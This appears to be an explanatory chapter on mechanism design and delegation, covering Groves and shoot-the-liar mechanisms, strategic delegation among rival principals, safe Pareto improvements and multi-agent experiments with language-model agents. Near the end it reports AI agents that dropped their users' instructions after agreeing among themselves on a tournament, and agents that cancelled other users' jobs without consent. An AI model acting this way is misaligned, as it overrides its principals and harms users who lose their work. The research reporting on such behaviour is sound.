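Two-stage Groves transfers may also leave some agents worse off than if they had stayed out. Kunimoto and Zhang studied this for a seller with signal θ₁ and a buyer with signal θ₂, both uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The good is worth θ₁ + γ₁θ₂ to the seller and θ₂ + γ₂θ₁ to the buyer, where γ₁ and γ₂, both between 0 and 1, measure how much each trader's value depends on the other's signal.

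Each trader has only one signal here, so a mechanism can choose efficiently. The difficulty is doing so without a subsidy while keeping both traders willing to take part. No one-stage mechanism can do this for any values of γ₁ and γ₂ in that range, and Kunimoto and Zhang prove that the two-stage Groves mechanism can't either.

Suppose γ₁ is 1/3 and γ₂ is 1/2, so that trade is efficient when θ₂ is above three quarters of θ₁. A seller with a signal of 1 expects 0.78 from the mechanism, but keeping the good would be worth 1.17 on average, so the seller loses 0.39 by taking part. A buyer with a signal of 0 expects to gain 0.09. If the principal charged every buyer an extra 0.09 and passed it on to the seller, this seller would still be 0.29 short. That shortfall is twice the average gain from trade, so a subsidy to cover it would cost more than the trade is worth.

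#### Fining the other party's lies

Kunimoto and Zhang propose an alternative based on a "shoot-the-liar" mechanism, also by Mezzetti. Honest traders pay nothing unless they trade, and the second reports serve to detect lies. With the same γ₁ and γ₂, the rules are as follows:

- If the buyer reports a signal below 3/4 and the good changes hands, the buyer pays its full value, as calculated from both signals.
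- If the buyer reports a signal of 3/4 or more, it always gets the good, at a price of 5θ₁/2 − 3θ₁²/4.
- If the trader that ends up with the good reports a value that does not match the first-stage signals, the other trader pays a large fine.

For example, if θ₁ is 0.4 and θ₂ is 0.6, the good is worth 0.6 to the seller and 0.8 to the buyer, and the buyer pays 0.8. If the seller claimed a signal of 0.6, the price would be 0.9, but the buyer would then find the good worth only 0.8, and the seller would pay the fine.

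The cutoff at 3/4 exists because the seller can detect a buyer's lie only by keeping the good. A buyer that understates its signal may lose the good to the seller, who would then notice the discrepancy. But a buyer that reports 0.8 when its signal is 0.9 is certain to get the good, so the seller can't detect the lie. The price for reports above the cutoff therefore doesn't depend on the report.

That price averages 1, which is also the average value of the good to a buyer with a signal of 3/4. Buyers with higher signals expect to gain, but they can still lose in a particular trade. For example, if the seller's signal is 1, the buyer pays 1.75 for a good worth at most 1.5. Traders must therefore commit before hearing each other's reports.

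Whether the seller will join depends on γ₁ and γ₂. In the 2020 analysis, the scheme works whenever γ₂ is no larger than γ₁, and in simulations it also works for every γ₁ when γ₂ is at most 0.77. It fails, for example, when γ₁ is 0.5 and γ₂ is 0.8, where the buyer's value depends much more on the seller's information than the seller's value does on the buyer's. The published version, *Efficient bilateral trade with interdependent values* (2026), makes a weaker general claim. Its main condition guarantees voluntary trade that is approximately efficient, and it gives separate conditions for exact efficiency.

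The problem is easier if only the seller has private information. Kunimoto and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient bilateral trade via two-stage mechanisms*, show that both the two-stage Groves mechanism and the shoot-the-liar mechanism lead to efficient, voluntary trade in that case. Liu, Lu and Shi (2026), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade under Sequential Revelation*, find that with private values, trade can also be efficient without a second report or a subsidy if the buyer learns its value first and the seller signs before learning its own. This may fail if values are interdependent.

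Fining the other party does not remove the indifference in the second stage, and it may make the consequences worse. Because a buyer loses nothing by falsely reporting that the good was disappointing, it could threaten to do so unless the seller paid it. The seller would pay more to avoid a larger fine.

### Checking an announcement with an offer

In 1988 John Moore and Rafael Repullo published another way to use a later stage, for cases where the agents know the facts but a court or other principal cannot verify them. The principal offers an agent a choice that only some types would accept, rather than waiting for experience to reveal the truth.

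*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) explains the design with an example from Oliver Hart and John Moore. A good is worth either 14 or 10 to a buyer. The buyer and seller both know which, and the principal wants the buyer to pay the true value.

1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". If it announces "high", it pays 14 and the procedure ends.
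2. If the buyer announces "low", the seller can accept this or challenge it. If the seller accepts, the buyer pays 10.
3. If the seller challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and can then buy the good for 6. If it buys, the seller receives both the 6 and the fine. If it refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9 and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

The table gives the buyer's payoff first and the seller's second.

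| What happens | Good worth 14 | Good worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer announces "high" | 0, 14 | −4, 14 |
| Buyer announces "low", no challenge | 4, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Challenge, buyer accepts the offer | −1, 15 | −5, 15 |
| Challenge, buyer refuses the offer | −2, −2 | −4, −4 |

The buyer accepts the offer of 6 only if the good is worth 14, so the seller gains by challenging a false "low" (15 instead of 10) and loses by challenging a true one (−4 instead of 10). A buyer that foresees this tells the truth. Honesty is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, and in it nobody pays a fine. Moore and Repullo showed that a principal can achieve almost any goal this way if the agents know all the relevant facts and know that they all know them.

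#### A small doubt about the value

Aghion and colleagues prove that the design can fail if the agents are even slightly unsure of the value. Suppose the two values are equally likely, and the buyer and seller each receive a signal that is right at least about 99% of the time. The buyer's signal is much more accurate than the seller's, so when the two disagree, the buyer's is almost certainly right.

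Suppose the buyer always announced its signal honestly. A seller with a high signal who heard "low" would conclude that the buyer had received a low signal. With 1% noise in the example, the seller would be 99.5% sure that the good was worth 10, so it would not challenge. But a buyer with a high signal could then announce "low" and save 4, so honesty is not an equilibrium. Even if the agents can randomise, no equilibrium comes close to full honesty, however small the noise becomes.

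Uncertainty can also create bad equilibria. In a second example, the low signal is probably the right one when the signals disagree. In the bad equilibrium, the buyer always announces "low" and the seller never challenges. If the seller challenged, the buyer would infer that the seller had received a low signal, conclude that the good was worth 10, and refuse the offer, so the seller would lose by challenging.

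Aghion and colleagues extend this second result, under mild technical conditions, to every multi-stage mechanism whose goal violates Maskin's condition. The goal of having the buyer pay the good's true value violates it. When that value rises from 10 to 14, buying the good for 10 does not become less attractive to anyone compared with the alternatives, so the condition would require the price to stay at 10.

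*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) replies that agents usually know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and so considers a narrower kind of uncertainty. Other mechanisms may work under that assumption, but the one above still fails. The buyer in the first example already knows its own value best, which is why the seller does not dare to challenge. Aghion and colleagues draw a different lesson about contracts between firms, arguing that the outcome can be more efficient when the seller owns an asset that gives it a good alternative to trading.

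#### Fines and retaliation in the laboratory

People don't always follow the theory even when they know the good's value exactly. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2018) tested the mechanism in the laboratory with and without a small amount of uncertainty. Even without uncertainty, the mechanism failed to produce honest announcements in a substantial number of cases.

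Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that the large fines provoke retaliation against sellers who make legitimate challenges. In the example, a buyer caught lying about a good worth 14 gets −1 by accepting the offer and −2 by refusing it. Retaliating by refusing lowers the buyer's payoff by only 1, but it lowers the seller's from 15 to −2.

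A minority of vengeful buyers can undermine the mechanism. If a caught buyer refuses with probability r, the seller expects 15 − 17r from a challenge and 10 from letting the lie pass, so it should stop challenging once r exceeds 5/17, or about 29%. Buyers gain by lying if they expect to be challenged less than 80% of the time. Agents that cared only about their own payoffs would never retaliate, but slight uncertainty would still be a problem.

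Raising the buyer's fine would not discourage retaliation, because the buyer has already paid it when deciding whether to refuse. Fehr and colleagues instead revised their model of the agents to include reciprocity, which here means the willingness to accept a loss to hurt someone who has hurt you. The revised model explained the behaviour they observed and helped them design a new mechanism, which achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency.

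## Rival principals who set their agents' objectives

The designs so far have had a single principal, but often each agent has its own principal, and the principals compete. For example, the shareholders of rival companies each write a bonus plan for their own manager, and people who share a computer or a calendar may each send an AI agent to claim part of it. Each principal chooses its agent's objective partly for its effect on the other principals' agents, so that objective may differ from the principal's own.

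### Why an owner might not want a manager to maximise profit

Economists call this strategic delegation. John Vickers published the idea in 1985. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd developed it in 1987, as did Steven Sklivas in a separate paper that year. In their models, the owners of rival firms choose their managers' objectives, everyone learns these objectives, and then the managers compete.

Suppose two firms make the same product. When they produce q₁ and q₂, the price exceeds the cost of a unit by 1 − q₁ − q₂, so firm 1 earns q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂). If both managers maximise profit, each firm produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. Now let owner 1 tell its manager to maximise profit plus θ₁ per unit of output, and let owner 2 do the same with θ₂. Manager 1's best response is q₁ = (1 + θ₁ − q₂)/2, and solving this together with manager 2's best response gives

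q₁ = (1 + 2θ₁ − θ₂)/3.

Raising θ₁ increases firm 1's output and reduces firm 2's, because manager 2 produces less when it knows that firm 1 will produce more. If only owner 1 rewards output, its best choice is θ₁ = 1/4. Firm 1 then produces 1/2 and earns 1/8, which is more than it earned when its manager maximised profit. Firm 2 earns 1/16.

But owner 2 can do the same. Owner 1's profit is (1 − θ₁ − θ₂)(1 + 2θ₁ − θ₂)/9, which is highest when 4θ₁ = 1 − θ₂. Owner 2's condition is symmetric, so both choose 1/5. Each firm then produces 2/5 and earns only 2/25, or 18/225. An owner who alone went back to plain profit would earn even less, 16/225. The owners therefore face a prisoner's dilemma when they choose their agents' objectives.

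Their customers gain from it. The table adds two benchmarks, a cartel that maximises joint profit and a market where the price equals cost.

| | Output per firm | Profit per firm | Customers' gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| Managers maximise profit | 1/3 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 ≈ 0.444 |
| Owners also reward output | 2/5 | 2/25 | 8/25 | 12/25 = 0.48 |
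| Price equals cost | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 = 0.5 |

Whether strategic delegation improves efficiency therefore depends on whose payoffs count. If only the two owners count, the cartel outcome is efficient, and both owners end up worse off when they both reward output. If customers count too, rewarding output raises total surplus from 4/9 to most of the way toward the maximum of 1/2.

The effect can also go the other way. If firms sell similar but not identical products and choose prices instead of quantities, owners want less aggressive managers, since a rival that expects a high price will raise its own. Suppose each firm has no costs and sells 1 − p + p′/2 units, where p is its own price and p′ is its rival's. If both managers maximise profit, each firm charges 0.67 and earns 0.44. Owners do best by charging their managers 1/11 for each unit sold, which raises prices to 0.73 and each firm's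 profit to 0.46 but leaves customers worse off.

### Public, secret and renegotiable objectives

Fershtman, Judd and Ehud Kalai showed in 1991 that rival principals can also support cooperative outcomes in equilibrium if everyone can see the contracts they give their agents. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which each principal gets 3 if both agents cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector's principal gets 5 while the other gets 0. Each principal could promise its agent a small fixed bonus if the principal gets at least 3. An agent facing a cooperator earns this bonus whether it cooperates or defects, and an agent facing a defector cannot earn it at all. Since neither action changes an agent's pay, the agents are willing to cooperate if both principals have offered this contract and defect otherwise. A principal would not gain by telling its agent to maximise the principal's payoff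 instead, because both agents would then defect and the principal would get 1 rather than 3.

This arrangement, like the second reports in two-stage Groves transfers, relies on indifferent agents doing what the designer hopes. Two agents with these contracts would be as willing to defect on each other as to cooperate.

Michael Katz examined the more serious weakness, also in 1991. An objective influences a rival only if the rival knows about it. Suppose both firms are producing 2/5 because their owners reward output, and owner 1 can secretly rewrite its manager's contract. Firm 2 will go on producing 2/5 because it hasn't seen the change. Firm 1 can then raise its profit from 0.08 to 0.09 by cutting its output to 3/10, so owner 1 tells its manager to maximise profit instead. Owner 2 reasons the same way, and both firms return to 1/3. In the prisoner's dilemma, a principal could secretly replace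 the bonus contract and collect 5 when its agent defects against a cooperator.

Publishing the contract does not help if the owner and manager can privately renegotiate it afterwards, because a rival who expects this will ignore the published version. Software might make objectives easier to observe, since a principal can publish a program's code, but rivals also have to know that the published program is the one that will run.

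### When rivals share an agent

Rival principals sometimes delegate their decisions to the same intermediary, such as a pricing platform or a cartel. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, examine when such delegation cannot change the outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, an intermediary can sustain only mutual defection if it cannot respond when a player leaves. If it can punish a player for leaving, it can sustain any plan that gives each player an average payoff of at least 1, the amount each can secure alone. The mediators that language models designed in the CoopEval experiments relied on this kind of threat.

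Mutual cooperation is good when the players are fishing crews sharing a lake, but when they are two shops and cooperating means charging a high price, a regulator would rather they defect. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove that even the strongest intermediary has only one plan the players will accept if and only if, after a suitable rescaling of payoffs, one outcome has two properties: each player can secure its payoff from that outcome by playing its own part, and every other outcome has a lower total payoff. Any other plan would then give at least one player less than it could secure alone, and that player would leave.

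Suppose the regulator fines a shop t for charging a high price. At t = 2.5, each shop earns only 0.5 when both charge high prices, so that plan fails. But the platform can make the shops take turns undercutting each other, so that each earns 5 one day and loses 2.5 the next, an average of 1.25. Only a fine above 3 rules out this plan too. The regulator needs a fine this large even though low prices were dominant from the start, because players with a dominant action can still jointly hand over their choices. In other games, the fines that rule out collusion are often much smaller than those that would make the desired action dominant.

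### Failures of control and failures of cooperation

In the duopoly, managers pursue exactly the objectives their owners chose. Real agents may have objectives their principals never intended, or pursue the intended ones badly. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies games in which each principal has one agent, only the agents act, and the agents' payoffs may differ from their principals'.

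In their running example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car and the beach road is worth 2. If both cars choose the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road.

| | Motorway | Beach road |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Beach road | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The motorway is dominant, so both cars take it, for a total payoff of 6 instead of the possible 8. If the passengers have the same payoffs as their cars, this is purely a failure of cooperation. Now suppose that passenger 1 loves the sea, so the beach road is worth 6 to them and the motorway 2, with the same congestion penalties. Car 1 still takes the motorway, and its passenger gets −1. This is a failure of control, because if car 1 had had its passenger's objective, it would have taken the beach road and each passenger would have received 6.

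Sourbut and colleagues divide each kind of failure into an alignment problem and a capabilities problem, and measure all four on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the values for the two cars when passenger 1 loves the sea.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment (IA) | 1 minus half the distance between the agent's and the principal's payoffs, after shifting and rescaling both to a standard size | 0.16 for car 1, 1 for car 2 |
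| Individual capability (IC) | How far the agent gets from its worst possible response to its best | 1 for both |
| Collective alignment (CA) | 1 minus the average distance between each agent's rescaled payoffs and the agents' combined payoffs | 0.35 |
| Collective capability (CC) | How much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome the agents close by working together | 0 |

These measures lead to a limit on how much the principals can lose. If the agents' payoffs are on the same scale as their principals', the average loss per principal, compared with the best outcome for the principals, is at most

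(4K/n) Σᵢ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + (w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀).

Here n is the number of principals, m̂ᵢ is the strength of principal i's preferences, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures distance. The agents' average payoff is w* in their best outcome, w₀ in their worst equilibrium, and w_ε in the worst outcome that could result from their individual mistakes. So the three terms cover misaligned objectives, incompetent agents and poor cooperation.

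When both passengers agree with their cars, the first two terms are zero and the third is 1 × (4 − 3) = 1, which is exactly what each passenger loses on average. When passenger 1 loves the sea, the general version of the bound on the average loss is more than 8, although the passengers lose only 5 even in the worst outcome. The bound is therefore informative when agents' objectives are close to their principals' and can be useless when they are not.

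Principals can do badly even when they control their agents perfectly. Sourbut and colleagues construct games where every agent is competent and shares its principal's objective, yet the only equilibrium loses nearly all the possible welfare. This can happen even when the agents' interests are almost identical. If the traveller's dilemma from the CoopEval experiments allowed prices up to 100 instead of 5, the two agents would have nearly the same interest in high prices, but each would want to undercut the other, so the only equilibrium would still be for both to name 2.

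Agents that cooperate perfectly can also fail their principals if their scores weight the principals' interests wrongly. Suppose the last parking space is worth 5 points to car 1 and 6 to car 2. The cars maximise their total score by giving the space to car 2. If it was worth £50 to car 1's passenger and £6 to car 2's, the cars have chosen badly, even though each car's score ranks the outcomes as its passenger would.

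Cooperating agents may also give up what their principals asked for. In an August 2026 experiment quoted in *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, Anthropic gave several copies of the model Mythos 5 conflicting goals for one shared codebase. The agents agreed to hold a tournament for the best-performing application. The losers then handed the codebase to the winner and dropped their users' instructions. That was probably better than endlessly overwriting one another's work, but the users had not agreed to the tournament.

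In simulations with small random games, the principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures, and alignment mattered more than capabilities. Sourbut and colleagues suggest this is because coordinating is easy in small games. They also found alignment easier to estimate from limited data, since judging capability requires knowing what else the agents could have achieved, alone and together.

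The theory leaves out principals who choose their agents with rivals in mind. This omission matters because such a principal can gain from misalignment. In the duopoly, owner 1 gained when it alone rewarded output, deliberately giving its manager a different goal from its own.

### Substitute objectives that leave nobody worse off

Rival principals could do better by agreeing on their agents' objectives, but to agree they usually need some idea of what would happen without a deal. If each expects to get the better outcome without one, neither will accept an even split. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for agreements that avoid this problem. A safe Pareto improvement changes the agents' instructions so that every principal is at least as well off, and sometimes better off, however the agents would have played the original game.

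Suppose two fishing companies claim the same bay, and each sends a representative. Each representative can insist or yield, and can come with or without lawyers. If only one side brings lawyers, it gets 6 and the other gets nothing. The remaining payoffs are as follows:

| Company 1, company 2 | Both bring lawyers | Neither does |
|---|---|---|
| Insist, insist | −8, −8 | −2, −2 |
| Insist, yield | 3, 1 | 4, 2 |
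| Yield, insist | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Yield, yield | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

Whatever the other side does, yielding with lawyers is better than either action without them, so both representatives bring lawyers. It is hard to predict whether they will then insist or yield. Each wants to insist if the other yields, and there are equilibria in which company 1 wins, company 2 wins, or each representative insists at random one time in ten.

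The companies can agree to send their representatives without lawyers and with substitute objectives taken from the middle column. For example, a representative who insists against one who yields scores 3, although its company really gets 4. The representatives now face an exact copy of the game they would have played with lawyers, so they should play it the same way. If they would have clashed, they still clash, but the companies lose 2 each instead of 8. If company 1 would have won, it still wins and gets 4 instead of 3, while company 2 gets 2 instead of 1. Both companies gain in every row, so they can sign the agreement without agreeing on which row will occur.

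The substitute scores are essential because representatives who used the true payoffs in the last column would fear a clash less and, in the random equilibrium, insist twice as often. A company that would have got 3 by insisting with lawyers might instead yield and get 2. The agreement must also be binding and visible, because a company that secretly sent lawyers would get 6.

The reasoning assumes, as *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) does, that agents never take strictly dominated actions and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is reasonable for agents that respond only to payoffs, but less certain for people or language models, which may behave differently once they know that the lawyers are absent.

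An agreement that prevents a bad outcome can also change how agents behave beforehand. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), the principals' programs renegotiate when they would otherwise reach an inefficient outcome. This leaves everyone at least as well off for any given pair of original programs. But if the companies knew that every clash with lawyers would end in a settlement worth 2 to each, insisting would never be worse than yielding, so both would have a reason to send programs that insist more often.

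A single principal can use the same kind of comparison. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers someone who decides which game two others will play. If one game is a safe improvement on another, the principal can choose it without predicting which equilibrium the players would reach in either. The principal can therefore compare mechanisms that have several equilibria, but only when one is a safe improvement on the other.

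#### How often such improvements exist

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) counted safe Pareto improvements in 350,000 random two-player games with three to nine actions per player. It compared substitute objectives with token games, in which the players commit to real actions and payments based on the result of a symbolic game, then play that game.

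In one of their examples, two players can each dare or swerve. They get −9 each if both dare and 3 each if both swerve, and a player who dares alone gets 5 while the other gets 1. Player 2 can also concede, which would give player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0, but never would. In the token game, the players write "dare" or "swerve" on paper. If player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 actually concedes and player 1 pays it 3, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. With suitable rules for the other cases, every payoff v becomes v/2 + 2.5. This rescaling does not change anyone's best choice, and no payoff falls because none was above 5.

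| What the principals can agree on | Games with a safe improvement | Games where both can gain |
|---|---|---|
| A single outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Substitute objectives | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Substitute objectives and payments | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game, destroying some payoff | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Token game and payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

In most of the games that make up the 46.3%, only one player can gain, while the other stays exactly where it was. A principal with nothing to gain may not bother to sign, or may demand a share that the method cannot give it. If both must benefit, token games with payments do only slightly better than substitute objectives with payments.

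When substitute objectives work, the players also agree more often on which improvement to adopt. Both players preferred the same improvement in about 97% of the games where substitute objectives without payments could help, compared with 37% of the games where both could gain from a token game with payments. In the remaining cases, they would have to bargain over which improvement to adopt, which brings back some of the original problem. However, finding the best token game is computationally easy, whereas Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that finding substitute objectives is NP-complete under certain assumptions about how the agents play.

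These percentages are for games with randomly drawn payoffs, whereas payoffs in real disputes follow patterns. Lawyers, weapons and advertising wars are consistently expensive, so safe improvements may be more common where rivals spend heavily on threats, though the experiment doesn't test this.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also describe a scheme that works in almost every game where the total payoff can vary. In the same game of dare and swerve, but without the option to concede, the total is 6 unless both players dare, when it is −18. The players write tokens and promise to play an outcome worth 6 whatever the tokens are, but to divide it so that each gets the payoff that corresponds to the tokens. If both tokens are "dare", this leaves 24 over, and the players sell an outsider the right to that money in advance. In the random equilibrium, each player dares one time in six, so the right is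 worth 24/36 = 2/3. If the buyer pays this much, the players' expected total rises from 16/3 to 6, the most the game allows. The buyer must have no way to influence play, since it profits when both tokens are "dare".

### One agent per person or one agent for everyone

Many principals already use language-model agents alongside other people's agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how well this serves the group in 77 simulated scenarios where several users wanted more from a shared resource than it could provide. In some runs, each user had their own agent, and the agents could message one another. In others, a single coordinator agent served everyone. The study used five models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, though not every model in every setting.

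There were four settings:

- Between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs.
- Four programmers wanted to get their code into a release before a deadline, with time to test only some of it.
- Urgent patients called a clinic with a full calendar, where booking one meant moving somebody else's routine appointment.
- Groups of 4 to 16 people ordered food or booked a trip together, and one of them had a special request, such as paying more than an even share.

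The table gives results for three of the settings. For computing and the software release, the score is the value of completed work as a share of the highest possible value. For the clinic, it is the share of cases where the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
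|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the group bookings, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as separate agents did. In the computing setting, results fell to 7% and 2% when agents could not send messages. In the clinic, however, where agents could also read shared notes, Opus 5 agents did better without messages (81%) than with them (70%).

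#### Conflict or poor coordination?

Most of the evidence suggests that these gaps come from poor coordination rather than rival objectives. Besides having a different objective from a team, a coordinator sees every request and knows that nobody else will act. In the computing setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. The inactive agents never submitted their users' jobs, so they were not pursuing those users' interests at the others' expense.

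The group bookings failed partly because agents ordered before reading their messages. Somebody had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases. Agents that had not received the request honoured it much less often.

Some behaviour did look like conflict. In the computing setting, the GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, compared with about 0.6 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, presumably because some jobs had to be cancelled or shrunk. In most group bookings by separate agents, at least one agent also made a change that went against the special request, but the study doesn't establish that these changes caused the lower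 scores. Another language model judged whether an agent had consent, and its judgements weren't checked against human judgement.

The researchers then tried several remedies, none of which gave the agents a common principal.

- In the clinic, they told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, above the coordinators' results. A coordinator with the same instructions might have improved too.
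- In the software release, they added a team leader and told everyone which changes mattered most and which one to drop. Both models reached 97%, though with only five runs per scenario.
- In the group bookings, they stopped agents from ordering until they had read their messages. This rescued 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran them again. Letting only a leader place the order rescued 47%, so it made almost no difference.

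These are mostly what Sourbut and colleagues call failures of capability, because the agents could have served their users much better with the objectives they had.

The remedies still need somebody with authority over all the agents, such as the clinic or the owner of the booking platform. Someone must also decide whose payoffs count. A team leader who ranked jobs by value improved use of the computing budget in teams of every size, and did better than the coordinator in teams with four or eight users. But the budget could not cover every job, so the ranking left some users with unfinished work. A user who expects their jobs to rank near the bottom has a reason to prefer an agent that ignores the leader.
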